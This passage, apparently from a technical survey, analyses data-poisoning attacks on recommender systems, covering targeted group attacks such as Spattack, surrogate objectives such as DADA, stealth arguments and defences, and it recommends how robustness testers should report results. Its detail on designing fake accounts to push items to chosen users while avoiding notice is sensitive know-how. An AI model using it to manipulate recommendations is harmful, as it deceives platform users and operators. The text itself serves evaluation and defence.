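A rise from 3 stars to 4 is a relative change of 50%.

They then looked for the source of the spillover by updating one half of the model at a time. When they updated only the users' vectors, the target's rating rose by less than 30% of the possible amount in the chosen cluster and barely moved elsewhere. When they updated only the items' vectors, the rise was much larger, but it spread to other clusters. Since all clusters share the target item's vector, a change of Δv in it changes the rating in cluster g by the dot product of Δv and the cluster's own vector:

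$$\Delta \text{rating}_g = \tilde{u}_g \cdot \Delta v$$

Shams and Leith publish these vectors for MovieLens, and multiplying them gives the following rises after 100 fake ratings.

| Real ratings of the target before the attack | Rise in the chosen cluster | Rise in the other three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in the chosen cluster, none elsewhere | 2.2 stars | 1.4, 1.4 and 1.5 stars |
| None in the chosen cluster, 5 in each of the others | 2.7 stars | 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 stars |

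In the first case, the other clusters got about two-thirds of the intended effect, and Shams and Leith write that the attack "effectively fails to be focused on the target cluster". In the second, a few real ratings from the other clusters kept the item's predicted rating there almost unchanged. Shams and Leith conclude that a simple attack can target a cluster "precisely", but their data support this only for items that the other clusters have already rated.

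Real ratings of the target protect mainly the cluster they come from. In a version of the experiment based on MovieLens-1M, the relative change in the chosen cluster fell from about 90% to 30% as the number of real ratings its members gave the target rose from 0.05 to 2.5 times the number of fake ratings. Real ratings from other clusters gave the chosen cluster almost no protection. Anyone evaluating a targeted attack should therefore report how many people inside and outside the group had already rated the target.

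A rise of 1.4 stars doesn't necessarily put an item in anyone's recommendation list. When Shams and Leith updated only the item vectors and counted predicted ratings of at least 4 as hits, the chosen cluster got a hit as long as its real ratings of the target didn't outnumber the fake ones. They don't report hits for the other clusters, so the spillover in actual recommendations remains unknown.

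### One score for both groups

An attacker who wants hits inside the group and none outside has two goals. Yan and colleagues combine them in a measure called the γ-group exposure ratio:

$$\gamma\text{-GER@}K = \gamma\,\mathrm{ER@}K(\text{target}) + (1-\gamma)\big(1-\mathrm{ER@}K(\text{non-target})\big)$$

The weight γ is between 0 and 1. A higher value gives more importance to reaching the target group, and a lower one to sparing everyone else. In their main comparison γ is 0.5, which simplifies the formula to

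$$0.5\text{-GER@}K = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{ER@}K(\text{target}) - \mathrm{ER@}K(\text{non-target})\big)$$

So the score depends only on the difference between the two rates. In the camping shop, attack A scores 0.50 and attack B scores 0.79. Without an attack, the score is 0.51, because the recommender already favoured hikers slightly. Attack A scores lower than that even though it reached five times as many hikers as the recommender did by itself.

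Hits on non-hikers may not harm the seller, and may even lead to a few sales. Penalizing them is justified when the attacker has a reason to avoid reaching other people, such as a fear of being noticed.

An item that everyone sees scores γ and an item that nobody sees scores 1 − γ, so both score 0.5 when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0, an attack with no effect gets a perfect score if nobody outside the group saw the item before the attack.

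The score also weights each hiker much more heavily than each non-hiker. Reaching one more hiker adds 0.5/50 to the score, and reaching one more non-hiker subtracts 0.5/910, so one hiker offsets 18 non-hikers. This number grows as the target group gets smaller.

### Spattack's results

Yan and colleagues use this score to evaluate Spattack, their attack on federated recommenders. The malicious devices simulate two sets of users, one resembling the target group and one resembling everyone else, then use their updates to move the target item towards the first set and away from the second. The share of malicious users is 0.1% on MovieLens-1M (about six devices) and 0.2% on both MovieLens-100K (about two) and Steam (about eight).

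They compare Spattack with seven attacks that aim at all users. The table shows Spattack and the best-scoring rival in each setting.

| Dataset and K | Spattack: inside | Spattack: outside | Spattack: score | Best rival | Rival: inside | Rival: outside | Rival: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, 5 | 100% | 6.31% | 96.85 | A-hum | 100% | 13.90% | 93.05 |
| MovieLens-100K, 10 | 100% | 38.40% | 80.80 | PIECKIPE | 42.86% | 0.96% | 70.95 |
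| MovieLens-1M, 5 | 100% | 3.82% | 98.09 | PSMU | 100% | 31.96% | 84.02 |
| MovieLens-1M, 10 | 100% | 12.28% | 93.86 | PoisonFRS | 32.98% | 0.07% | 66.46 |
| Steam, 5 | 100% | 6.28% | 96.86 | A-hum | 100% | 9.59% | 95.21 |
| Steam, 10 | 100% | 57.72% | 71.14 | PIECKUEA | 77.05% | 4.09% | 86.48 |

Spattack reaches the whole target group every time and has the best score in five of the six settings. For lists of five, it reaches clearly fewer users outside the group than other attacks that also reach the whole group. On MovieLens-1M, for example, PSMU reaches users outside the group at more than eight times Spattack's rate.

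Opposite failures can produce the same score. On MovieLens-1M with K = 10, five rival attacks all score 50, although three put the target in every user's list and two put it in nobody's.

Spattack's only loss, on Steam with K = 10, depends on the choice of γ. The inside rates for Steam fit a target group of 61 people. If the group is that size, PIECKUEA reached 47 of them and about 150 of the other 3,700 users, while Spattack reached all 61 and about 2,130 others. Spattack would score higher only if γ were above 0.70.

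In other cases, the attack that reaches more people outside the target group gets the higher score. On MovieLens-1M with K = 10, PoisonFRS reached a third of the target group and only about four other people. Spattack reached the whole group and more than 700 others, and scored 27 points higher. An attacker who had to avoid attention might still prefer PoisonFRS.

Yan and colleagues also tested Spattack with parts removed. The basic version, without any of the refinements, reached nobody in either group on MovieLens-1M and Steam. Removing only the step that adjusts the weights of the two groups during training cut the inside rate from 100% to 79.49% and the outside rate from 12.28% to 1.00% on MovieLens-1M with K = 10. The results for the reduced versions are consistent with a target group of 39 users. If the full version attacked the same group, the step added 8 users inside it and about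 680 users outside it. The score still rose from 89.2 to 93.9.

### A target group of seven people

The size of the group matters as much as the rates. On MovieLens-100K, the main target group has seven users. Even if their results are treated as independent, the exact 95% interval for seven hits out of seven starts at 59%. The outside rate of 6.31% is about 59 people, so Spattack reached more than eight users outside the group for every user in it, with lists of only five films.

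In another experiment on this dataset, Yan and colleagues changed the length of the list that defines the group. The last three columns below are calculated from their rates and group sizes.

| Films on the list | Target users | Inside, K = 5 | Outside, K = 5 | People reached outside | Score | Target users' share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 100% | 10.23% | 93 | 94.89 | 24% |
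| 10 | 7 | 100% | 6.31% | 59 | 96.85 | 11% |
| 15 | 2 | 100% | 5.74% | 54 | 97.13 | 4% |

As the list gets longer, the score rises and the target users' share of the hits falls. The attack on two people has the highest score of the three, yet 54 of the 56 people who saw the item were outside the target group. However, the share of hits tends to be low for any small group. An attack that reached both members of a two-person group and only one other person would still have a share of just 67%. Even so, the share is useful because it measures how many of the people who saw the item were targets, which the score does not.

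Yan and colleagues give the group's size only for this dataset, and some of their other figures are hard to match with it. In one test of a defended recommender on MovieLens-100K, an attack reached 76.50% of the target group, which isn't possible with one item and seven people. In a test on a different type of federated recommender, also on MovieLens-100K, Spattack reached 95.32% of the group. These experiments may have used other groups or averaged over several target items. Listing the group sizes alongside the results would have settled the question.

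### Defences that change who sees the item

Yan and colleagues tested Spattack against seven defences, most of which change how the server combines the devices' updates. The median was the most effective on the MovieLens datasets. For each number in the model, the server takes the middle value of the updates instead of their average, which removes the influence of a few extreme ones. This defence reduced Spattack's exposure ratio to 0 in both groups. Yan and colleagues argue that it is impractical because it also discards most of the honest updates and noticeably reduces accuracy, and say it stops working when at least 1% of users are malicious.

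The defences did much worse on Steam. With K = 10, all seven left the target item in the list of every member of the target group. They differed only in the share of users outside the group who also received it, which rose from 57.72% to 100% under three of them. Yan and colleagues say that Bulyan, which discards unusual updates and averages the rest, can strengthen the attack because it weakens the honest updates for rarely used items and so lets the malicious ones dominate.

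The combined score is a poor measure of these defences. A defence that lets the item reach everyone on Steam gives the attacker a score of 50, the same as the median, which stopped the attack on MovieLens. Another defence cut the outside rate on Steam to 10.97%, sparing more than 1,700 bystanders, but it raised the attacker's score from 71 to 95 because the target group still saw the item. The shop's operator would want fewer hits of both kinds, so a defender should compare the two rates directly.

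### Whether a narrow attack is harder to notice

Yan and colleagues justify the penalty for spillover mainly on grounds of stealth. They argue that a narrow attack avoids people who would be suspicious of odd recommendations, such as younger users, and disturbs the system less. Shams and Leith likewise say that limiting an attack to a subset of users makes discovery less likely. Lin and colleagues point out that changing one person's recommendations takes many related fake ratings, which can affect people outside the target group and make the attack easier to detect.

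Spattack's effect on accuracy gives the stealth argument some support. On Steam, the accuracy hit ratio for lists of ten was 7.97% without an attack, 7.86% under Spattack and 6.40% under A-hum, which put the target in every list. The rates on MovieLens-100K correspond to 80 correct recommendations among 943 users without an attack, 77 under Spattack and 74 under A-hum. This evidence is much less convincing because Spattack's result differs from each of the others by only three users, which could easily be due to chance.

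But an operator might also count how many lists each item appears in, which is simpler than measuring accuracy. On MovieLens-100K with K = 10, Spattack put the target in the lists of about 366 people, or 39% of eligible users, while the average film appears in 0.6% of lists. On Steam, the target reached about 58% of users, compared with 0.2% for the average game. A sudden rise of that size would be conspicuous, although it is smaller than the rise under attacks that reach everyone.

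The tests against defences are also inconclusive, because Yan and colleagues ran only Spattack against them and not a broad attack for comparison. These defences also inspect the updates that devices send, and an update can look ordinary whether its effect is narrow or broad.

A narrow attack can be easier to find than a broad one if the operator looks at groups separately. In the camping shop, attack B raises the number of lists containing the stove from 12 to 48, which might pass unnoticed in a large catalogue. But among hikers, the share of lists containing the stove rises from 4% to 60%, three times the rate that attack A reaches in any group. Stealth therefore depends on what the operator monitors, so an evaluator who claims that an attack is stealthy should name the detector and test a broad attack against it too.

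### Reporting a targeted attack

Evaluators should report how they defined the group and how many eligible users are inside and outside it. They should also give the rate and the number of people reached, both inside and outside the group, with and without the attack. Readers can compute the uplift, the spillover and the group's share of the hits from these figures. A combined score such as γ-GER should supplement these figures, never replace them, and should be reported with the value of γ and the score for no attack.

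With attack B, the promoted item reached 30 of 50 eligible hikers (60%) and 18 of 910 other eligible users (2.0%), compared with 2 and 10 without an attack. The score at γ = 0.5 is 0.79, against 0.51 for no attack. Spattack, tested on MovieLens-100K with lists of five, reached all 7 target users and about 59 of 935 others. Yan and colleagues give no exposure ratios without an attack. Two rival attacks reached nobody in either group, so the normal rates were probably close to zero, but one more row in the table would have shown them.

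## Objectives that stand in for the hit count

Attackers want to raise the hit count, which evaluators measure after the attack. To design the fake data, most attackers optimise a smoother quantity, called a surrogate objective, because a computer can't easily improve the hit count in small steps. The surrogate objective affects which users an attack reaches and how many hits it gets, so it also affects what a robustness test finds.

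### Why the hit count gives no direction

Suppose the stove is missing from the top-10 lists of three users. It scores 0.1 less than the lowest-scoring item in Ines's list, 1 less than the lowest in Jonas's and 3 less than the lowest in Kim's. A small change to the fake data raises the stove's score by 0.05 for all three users. This halves the gap for Ines, but the hit count is still 0.

In symbols, the hit count is

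$$H = \sum_{u} \mathbf{1}\big[s_{u,t} > c_u\big]$$

where s_{u,t} is the target's score for user u and c_u is the cutoff, the score it has to beat to enter the user's list. Plotted against a user's score, this is a step. Its slope is 0 on both sides and undefined at the edge, so a method that follows gradients has nothing to follow.

*Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Li, Di and Chen, 2022) lists two attacks, PoisonRec and CopyAttack, that do not use gradients and whose objective is the hit ratio itself. Each uses a neural network to propose fake users and adjusts the network according to the results. This requires the attacker to see real users' recommendations, which outsiders can rarely do.

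With a smooth objective J, the gradient with respect to the fake data F has two factors for each user:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial F} = \sum_{u} \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_{u,t}} \cdot \frac{\partial s_{u,t}}{\partial F}$$

The first factor is the user's weight, which is how much J rises when the target's score for that user rises slightly. The second is how easily the fake data can move that score. The attacker's choice of objective determines the weights. The formula leaves out other items' scores, which some objectives also use.

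### Three formulas and the users they favour

The simplest surrogate objective is the sum of the target's scores over all real users:

$$J_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{u} s_{u,t}$$

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) uses a weighted sum of predicted scores that covers several items and counts every user equally. The attacker can demote an item by giving it a negative weight. Since the scores before the attack are fixed, maximising this sum is the same as maximising the average prediction shift. Under both objectives, equal score gains for an item count equally, whether they move it into a user's top K, leave it outside, or go to a user who already sees it.

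Tang and colleagues use the log-softmax of the target's score:

$$J_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{u} \log p_u, \qquad p_u = \frac{e^{s_{u,t}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{u,i}}}$$

The fraction converts a user's scores for the whole catalogue into probabilities that add up to 1, and p_u is the target's probability. A user's weight is 1 − p_u, so the users for whom the target is least likely count most. In a large catalogue, almost every item has a probability near 0, so the weights are usually close to 1 for everyone, as in the sum. Unlike the sum, log-softmax also increases when the attacker lowers competing items' scores.

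The third option is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that smooths out the step:

$$J_{\text{sig}} = \sum_{u} \frac{1}{1 + e^{(c_u - s_{u,t})/b}}$$

Each term is near 0 when the target is far below the cutoff, 0.5 when it is at the cutoff and near 1 when it is far above. A user whose term has value g gets weight g(1 − g)/b, which is greatest at the cutoff. With a scale of b = 1, the weights are about 0.25 for Ines, 0.20 for Jonas and 0.05 for Kim.

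The table shows how each objective divides its total weight among the three users. The log-softmax weights assume that the ten items in each list have equal scores and that the rest of the catalogue scores too low to affect the weights.

| Objective | Ines (0.1 short) | Jonas (1 short) | Kim (3 short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Log-softmax | 32% | 34% | 35% |
| Sigmoid, b = 10 | 34% | 34% | 33% |
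| Sigmoid, b = 1 | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Sigmoid, b = 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | about 0% |

A sigmoid with a large scale behaves like the sum, while one with a very small scale is close to the hit count and gives almost no gradient for most users. Fang and colleagues (2020) set the scale, b, to 0.01 by default. With this setting, a user for whom the promoted item scores 0.1 below the cutoff has less than 1/5,000 of the weight of a user for whom it scores exactly at the cutoff. Whether this is too narrow depends on how spread out the recommender's scores are, so a report should give that spread along with b.

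Papers also differ in which gap they put into the sigmoid. *Band Together* uses the gap to the K-th item, as in the formula above. Fang and colleagues add up the gaps to all the items in the list, which rewards an attack for moving the target from tenth place to first. Moving up within the list helps an attacker who cares about position, but it doesn't increase the hit count.

### More score but fewer hits

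Suppose the attacker can make only one of two changes. An even change raises the stove's score by 0.9 for all three users. A focused change raises it by 0.2 for Ines and 1.1 for Jonas, and does not change it for Kim.

| Measure | Gain from the even change | Gain from the focused change |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of scores | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Log-softmax | 2.53 | 1.21 |
| Sigmoid, b = 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
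| Sigmoid, b = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The focused change produces twice as many hits with less than half the total gain in score. Only the sigmoid with the smaller scale ranks the two changes correctly. At b = 1, the sigmoid gives Ines the greatest weight at the start, but it still ranks the even change higher because it keeps rewarding increases in her score long after the stove has entered her list.

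A surrogate objective can also improve without producing any hits. Raising Kim's score for the stove by 2.9 would increase the sum more than either change in the table, but the stove would not appear in anyone's top-K list.

Fang and colleagues compared the sum with the sigmoid on 8,844 users' ratings of digital music. The table shows the average top-10 hit ratio of ten randomly chosen target items, which was 0.17% without an attack. SGLD, an attack from the 2016 paper, uses the sum. The attacks in the last two columns use the sigmoid but include only 400 real users in the objective, chosen either at random or because their ratings had the most influence on the target's predicted scores.

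| Fake users | SGLD (sum) | Sigmoid, all users | Sigmoid, 400 random users | Sigmoid, 400 influential users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.38% | 4.98% | 1.41% | 5.43% |
| 1% | 19.85% | 24.92% | 20.54% | 25.67% |
| 5% | 57.31% | 58.32% | 56.53% | 60.21% |

With 0.3% fake users, or about 27 accounts, the sigmoid attack on all users reached about 440 people and SGLD about 120. With 5% fake users, the two attacks reached almost the same number. The choice of objective seems to matter most when there are few fake users, although the two attacks also fill their fake profiles differently, which could explain part of the gap.

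Leaving most users out of the objective helped when the attacker kept influential users, whose own ratings do most to shape the predictions for the target. Using 400 influential users gave better results than using all users in nine of ten tests on two datasets, while using 400 random users gave worse results in all ten. Influential users aren't necessarily close to the cutoff.

### When the attacker can't see any real users

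All three formulas need the target's score for each real user, or at least an estimate from a surrogate model. In a federated recommender, the attacker can't see real users' vectors, so in PipAttack Zhang and colleagues use the accounts the attacker controls as stand-ins:

$$J_{\text{own}} = \sum_{a \in A} \log \hat{r}_{a,t}$$

A is the set of the attacker's accounts, and r̂ is an account's predicted interest in the target, between 0 and 1. The recommender computes r̂ by passing a raw score through a sigmoid, so an account's weight with respect to the raw score is 1 − r̂, which is largest for the accounts with the least predicted interest.

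This formula doesn't include real users. The attacker relies on the shared parts of the model to carry the effect over to them, which works best for users who resemble the controlled accounts. In principle, the objective could reach its maximum while no real user saw the target. An evaluator should not report success on the attacker's own accounts as a hit ratio, even if that success is what the attack optimises.

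Zhang and colleagues say that this objective needs a fairly large number of malicious users, because honest users' updates dilute the effect of a few false ones. They add one term that rewards a target vector that a separate classifier mistakes for the vector of a very popular item, since recommenders tend to over-recommend popular items, and another that keeps the malicious updates close to ordinary ones. The popularity term doesn't include any users, real or fake, so the only group it favours is people who tend to be recommended popular items.

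When a fifth of all users were malicious, the attack without the popularity term still put the target in every user's top-5 list. It took 17 rounds of training on MovieLens-1M and 14 on a dataset of Amazon phone products, more than the full attack needed. Since both versions ended at 100%, the number of rounds is a more useful comparison than the final exposure ratio. The stand-ins worked under favourable conditions, however. A fifth of MovieLens-1M is about 1,200 people, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over existing users' devices rather than opened new accounts. A handful of invented accounts would represent the real users less well.

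### DADA and the easy users

Li, Di and Chen tested whether existing attacks concentrate on the right users. They chose one target film at random from MovieLens-100K and trained WRMF, a matrix factorisation model, without any attack. They then classed users as easy if the film ranked in the top third of the catalogue for them, medium if it ranked in the middle third and difficult if it ranked in the bottom third.

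Li, Di and Chen ran three gradient-based attacks with about nine fake users, equal to 1% of the real ones. RevAdv, the attack by Tang and colleagues, uses log-softmax. TNA, by Fang and colleagues, and a later attack called PAPU use the sigmoid. In all three, the average gradient was larger for more difficult users, but the hits came mostly from easier ones. Nearly all of RevAdv's gain in top-50 hit ratio was among easy users, and the medium and difficult groups barely improved. Li, Di and Chen conclude that an attacker with few accounts should concentrate on people who already lean towards the target.

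They set two conditions for an objective that does this:

1. Among users whose lists lack the target, those with a higher score for it have a greater weight.
2. Users whose lists already contain the target have a weight of 0.

The part of their attack, DADA, that meets these conditions is

$$D_u = \begin{cases} -\log\big(1 - b_1 s_{u,t}\big) & \text{if the target is not in the list} \\ 0 & \text{if it is} \end{cases}$$

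Outside the list, the weight is proportional to b₁/(1 − b₁s_{u,t}), which grows as the score rises, provided that b₁s_{u,t} stays below 1.

The first condition compares users' raw scores, but a hit depends on how each score compares with that user's cutoff. Suppose the stove scores 0.8 for a user whose cutoff is 2.0 and 0.5 for a user whose cutoff is 0.6. The condition gives more weight to the first user, although the second is much closer to a hit. An objective based on the gap between score and cutoff would avoid this problem.

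Because of the second condition, the total can fall when the attack gains a hit. For a positive score, D_u is above 0 just before the target enters the list and drops to 0 as soon as it does. DADA's objective is therefore useful for choosing the next step but not for judging how well the attack has done. The condition also means that the objective does not reward pushing the target further past the cutoff. A target that barely enters a list on the surrogate model could easily miss it on the victim model.

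### Large communities

The second part of DADA deals with groups of users who have similar tastes. Similar users pull the fake data in similar directions, so Li, Di and Chen argue that the largest community dominates the design and the attack neglects everyone else. Their remedy gives more weight to users whose scores have risen least since the attack began:

$$V_u = \sigma\big(b_2(s_{u,t} - s^0_{u,t} - c)\big)$$

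Here σ is the sigmoid, s⁰ is the score before the attack, and c is the smallest change among all users. As before, a user who already has the target in their list contributes nothing.

To test the idea, they divided the users into three communities by clustering their vectors, and added fake accounts equal to 5% of the number of real users. On MovieLens-100K, RevAdv raised the top-50 hit ratio by 13.9 percentage points in one community and by less than 1 point in each of the others. The community-based objective, used alone, raised it by 19.7 points in that same community and by 7.5 and 2.7 points in the other two.

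The evidence that attacks concentrate on one community is stronger than the evidence that this community is the largest. The paper doesn't give the communities' sizes, but they can be calculated from how the results for the three communities average to the overall result. On MovieLens-100K, the community that RevAdv favoured has about 53% of users, which fits the claim, but TNA had its largest effect in the smallest community, which has about 21%. On Gowalla, all the older attacks had their largest effect in a community with about 23% of users, although another has about 54%. Size is evidently one of several influences, and an attack can have most of its effect on a small community whose vectors are easy to move.

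### What DADA gained

The main experiments promote five randomly chosen items at once and count a user as a hit if any of the five appears in their recommendations. The table shows top-10 hit ratios on MovieLens-100K with 1% fake users, averaged over five runs. NCF is a neural network recommender, and LightGCN works on the graph that links users to items.

| Attack | Objective | WRMF | NCF | LightGCN |
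|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.01% | 10.94% | 9.77% |
| PGA | Sum | 9.23% | 12.11% | 9.87% |
| RevAdv | Log-softmax | 10.17% | 12.29% | 10.08% |
| TNA | Sigmoid | 9.74% | 11.99% | 9.24% |
| PAPU | Sigmoid | 10.39% | 14.05% | 10.12% |
| DADA, easy users only | D | 11.45% | 14.18% | 10.19% |
| DADA, communities only | V | 10.78% | 13.75% | 10.11% |
| DADA | D and V | 12.20% | 15.13% | 10.40% |

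On WRMF, DADA raises the hit ratio from 9.01% to 12.20%, which Li, Di and Chen report as a 35.41% increase. That gain of 3.19 percentage points is about 30 of the 943 users, compared with about 13 for PAPU. DADA also has the highest hit ratio on NCF and LightGCN, even though it designs its fake users on WRMF, so the missing safety margin can't have hurt it badly. On LightGCN, its lead over PAPU is less than three users, which could be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

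The table also shows that an attack's success depends on more than its objective. As Li, Di and Chen print them, the objectives of TNA and PAPU differ only by a constant, because a sigmoid of x and a sigmoid of −x add up to 1. A constant doesn't change the gradient, so with the same b, the same fake data should be optimal for both attacks. Yet PAPU beats TNA by 2.1 points on NCF, about twice DADA's lead over PAPU. Li, Di and Chen attribute the weaker results of TNA and PGA to approximations in computing the gradient. Comparing complete attacks therefore can't show how much the objective contributes.

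In a cleaner test, Li, Di and Chen changed only one thing in RevAdv, giving a weight of 0 to users who already had a target item. Its top-50 hit ratio on MovieLens-100K rose from 41.67% to 42.31%, or by about six people. The version of DADA that only favours easy users reached 43.80%. The second condition seems to explain less than a third of that 2.13-point gain over RevAdv, and most of the rest probably comes from favouring easy users.

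### Measured gradients and the simple formula

The finding that attacks have larger gradients for difficult users doesn't follow from the formulas. Log-softmax gives these users slightly more weight, but the sigmoid gives them less whenever the target is below the cutoff. Yet TNA and PAPU, which use the sigmoid, also had larger gradients for difficult users.

One reason is that Li, Di and Chen measured the gradient with respect to the fake profiles, which includes both factors in the chain rule. They note that the second factor doesn't depend on the objective, but it does differ between users. In matrix factorisation, the same shift in the target's vector changes the target's score much more for some users than for others. If difficult users happened to respond strongly, their gradients could be large despite a small weight. The measured gradient also includes the effect of changes in other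 items' scores.

The choice of groups also affects the result. The easy group includes users for whom the target ranks in the top third of the MovieLens-100K catalogue, or about 560 films, so the target can rank 500th for an easy user, far outside a list of 50. The group also includes everyone who already sees the target. The sigmoid gives little weight to users whose scores are well above the cutoff, which lowers the group's average. A better test of the formula would split users by their distance from the cutoff and put those who already see the target in a separate group.

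Finally, the average depends on the size of each user's gradient but not its direction. Two difficult users can both have large gradients that cancel out because they pull the fake data in opposite directions. The measure in *Band Together* multiplies each user's share of the total gradient size by the cosine of the angle between that user's gradient and the combined one, so a user who pulls against the rest gets a negative value.

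The weights in the objective may therefore not be the main reason the older attacks did worse. The finding that the extra hits came from easy users still holds, because Li, Di and Chen measured it directly.

### What later work has changed

Wang, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, also support the focus on easy users. They assume that a seller persuades a few real customers to interact with the item, for instance by sending them vouchers, rather than adding fake accounts, and they look for the customers who would spread it furthest. Their objective includes the logarithm of a sigmoid of the target's score, which gives the greatest weight to users with the lowest scores. They then drop every user for whom the sigmoid is below 0.95, which removes the users with the most weight. In their charts, the number of hits rises steeply as this threshold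 increases.

When the researchers didn't retrain the recommender, the method's seven added interactions on Gowalla put an unpopular item in the top-50 lists of 41.4 other users on average, compared with 9.1 for the best simple rule. After retraining, the averages were 23.4 and 8.8, so the method still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

*Band Together* (2026) found that the users who most influence how its attack alters a product's image are mostly different from those who most influence how it alters the description. Optimising for everyone diluted the attack, and optimising for either group alone gave larger gains in hits. The paper doesn't make clear whether it counted these hits among all users or only within each group. If only within each group, part of the gain would come from choosing more responsive users.

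Research has also moved in directions that have little to do with easy users. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, still describe log-softmax and the sigmoid as the common choices. Their objection is that both push down the items already in a user's list, including the ones the user wants, and the loss of accuracy could reveal the attack. They instead minimise the squared gap between the target and each item in the list:

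$$L_{\text{sq}} = \sum_{u} \sum_{i \in L_K(u)} \big(s_{u,i} - s_{u,t}\big)^2$$

This objective pulls the target's score towards those of the listed items without rewarding it for beating them all. It is smallest when the target's score equals the list's average, which is enough for a place in the list. But the pull grows with the gap between the target's score and that average. If we count only the gap to the cutoff, Kim would get 73% of the total weight and Ines 2%, almost the reverse of what DADA recommends.

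Against a recommender called SASRec, the attack still put an unpopular Amazon beauty product in the top 10 for 4.29% of users, compared with 3.51% for the best rival. SASRec's accuracy, measured by hit ratio, was 7.32% under the attack, hardly better than the 7.27% under that rival and below the 7.70% without an attack. The difference in accuracy was much larger on a second recommender, where the rival with the most hits cut it from 7.56% to 3.72%, while the new attack cut it only to 7.33%.

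These results don't refute the case for easy users, because the squared gap is only one part of the attack. Zhao and colleagues also add a term that pushes the target away from irrelevant items and a method for making the fake histories more varied. In most tests, the attack was weakest with both removed. They didn't compare the squared gap with the sigmoid in otherwise identical attacks.

Objectives designed for top-K lists also exist outside the attack literature. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) proposes training more accurate recommenders by weighting each item by a sigmoid of its score minus the user's cutoff. An attacker could apply the same idea to a target item. Unlike DADA's second condition, it would keep weighting users after the target entered their lists. This would provide a safety margin on the victim model but use up effort that could win new hits.

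### Low hit counts in a robustness test

A weak attack makes a recommender look safer than it is. Li, Wang and colleagues made this argument in 2016 about attacks that follow fixed rules, and Tang and colleagues made it in 2020 about attacks that compute their gradients imprecisely. The argument applies equally to an attack's objective. On WRMF, a tester who used only PGA would have measured an uplift of 0.2 percentage points from nine fake accounts. DADA produced an uplift of 3.2 points with the same number, and a better attack might produce more.

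Testers can check for this problem by recording the surrogate model's hit count alongside the surrogate objective at every step. If the objective keeps improving while the hit count stays flat, the attack may be raising the target item's scores for the wrong users, and its failure is weak evidence of robustness. Keeping the fake data from the step with the most hits also makes sense, since that may not be the last step. Testers should choose the step by the surrogate's hit count and then measure the result on the victim model, because choosing it on the victim would give the attacker information that most attackers lack.

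A fair comparison of objectives keeps the rest of the attack the same, including how it fills the fake profiles and computes gradients. The sigmoid needs to be tested with more than one value of its scale b, because a bad choice can make it behave like the sum or leave it with almost no gradient. If every version fails, the number of users for whom the promoted item ranks just below the cutoff shows whether a slightly better attack or a few more accounts would be likely to succeed.

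*Band Together* says its defence works partly by disrupting the gradient information that attacks rely on. This could stop an attack from finding harmful changes without making the recommender any less sensitive to them. The low hit ratios under attack would then partly reflect the difficulty of finding those changes. A tester can check for this by designing an attack on an undefended copy of the recommender and using it against the defended one. If it gets more hits than an attack designed on the defended model, the original test understated the risk.

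## Group totals and individual users

Attack B put the stove in the lists of 30 of the 50 eligible hikers, a hit ratio of 60%. The ratio doesn't show which hikers those were, or whether they would still see the stove after the shop next retrained its recommender. A seller who wants to reach a particular customer needs to know both, as does an operator who wants to protect the users most at risk.

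### Each user's chance of a hit

A user's list can change between trainings with different random seeds, so each user has a probability of seeing the target:

$$q_u = \Pr\big[\,t \in L_K(u)\,\big]$$

To estimate it, an evaluator repeats the attack and the training many times and computes the share of runs in which that user's list contains the target. The expected hit ratio of a group S is the average of its members' probabilities:

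$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{HR@}K\big] = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{u \in S} q_u$$

This holds even if one user's hit makes another's more likely, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

Very different attacks can have the same average. Here are three patterns that would all give the hikers an expected hit ratio of 60%.

| Pattern | Each hiker's chance | Hikers reached in one training | Hikers reached at least once in ten trainings |
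|---|---|---|---|
| The same 30 every time | 100% for 30 hikers, 0 for 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Independent chances | 60% for all | Usually 23 to 37 | 50 |
| All or nothing | 60% for all | 50 or 0 | 50 |

The individual probabilities distinguish the first pattern from the other two. Telling the second from the third also requires the number of hits in each run.

Even when the average hit ratio is very high, the user who is hardest to reach may have little or no chance of seeing the target. In a group of 50, the expected hit ratio can be 98% even if one member never sees it.

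Estimating individual probabilities takes many runs. If a hiker sees the stove in 5 of 10 runs, the exact 95% interval for that hiker's probability is 19% to 81%. A hiker who never sees it in 10 runs could still have a probability of up to 31%.

The estimates are also more spread out than the true probabilities. If every hiker really had a 60% chance, about 5 of the 50 would still get three or fewer hits, or nine or more, in ten runs. The lowest estimate in a group therefore tends to be too low. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to find the users who seem hardest to reach and a fresh set to measure their chances.

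### Three aims for one budget

An attacker who can design fake accounts to influence particular users has to decide how to divide the accounts among those users. The attacker could maximise the sum of the q_u, and therefore the group's expected hit ratio. They could instead make the lowest q_u as high as possible, so that every member has some chance of seeing the item, or maximise q_u for one chosen user and ignore everyone else.

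Suppose three users have the following chances of a hit, depending on how many units of budget the attacker spends on each.

| User | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

With three units to spend, each aim leads to a different division.

| Aim | Units for A, B and C | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance for C | Total |
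|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 3, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Highest minimum | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reach C | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

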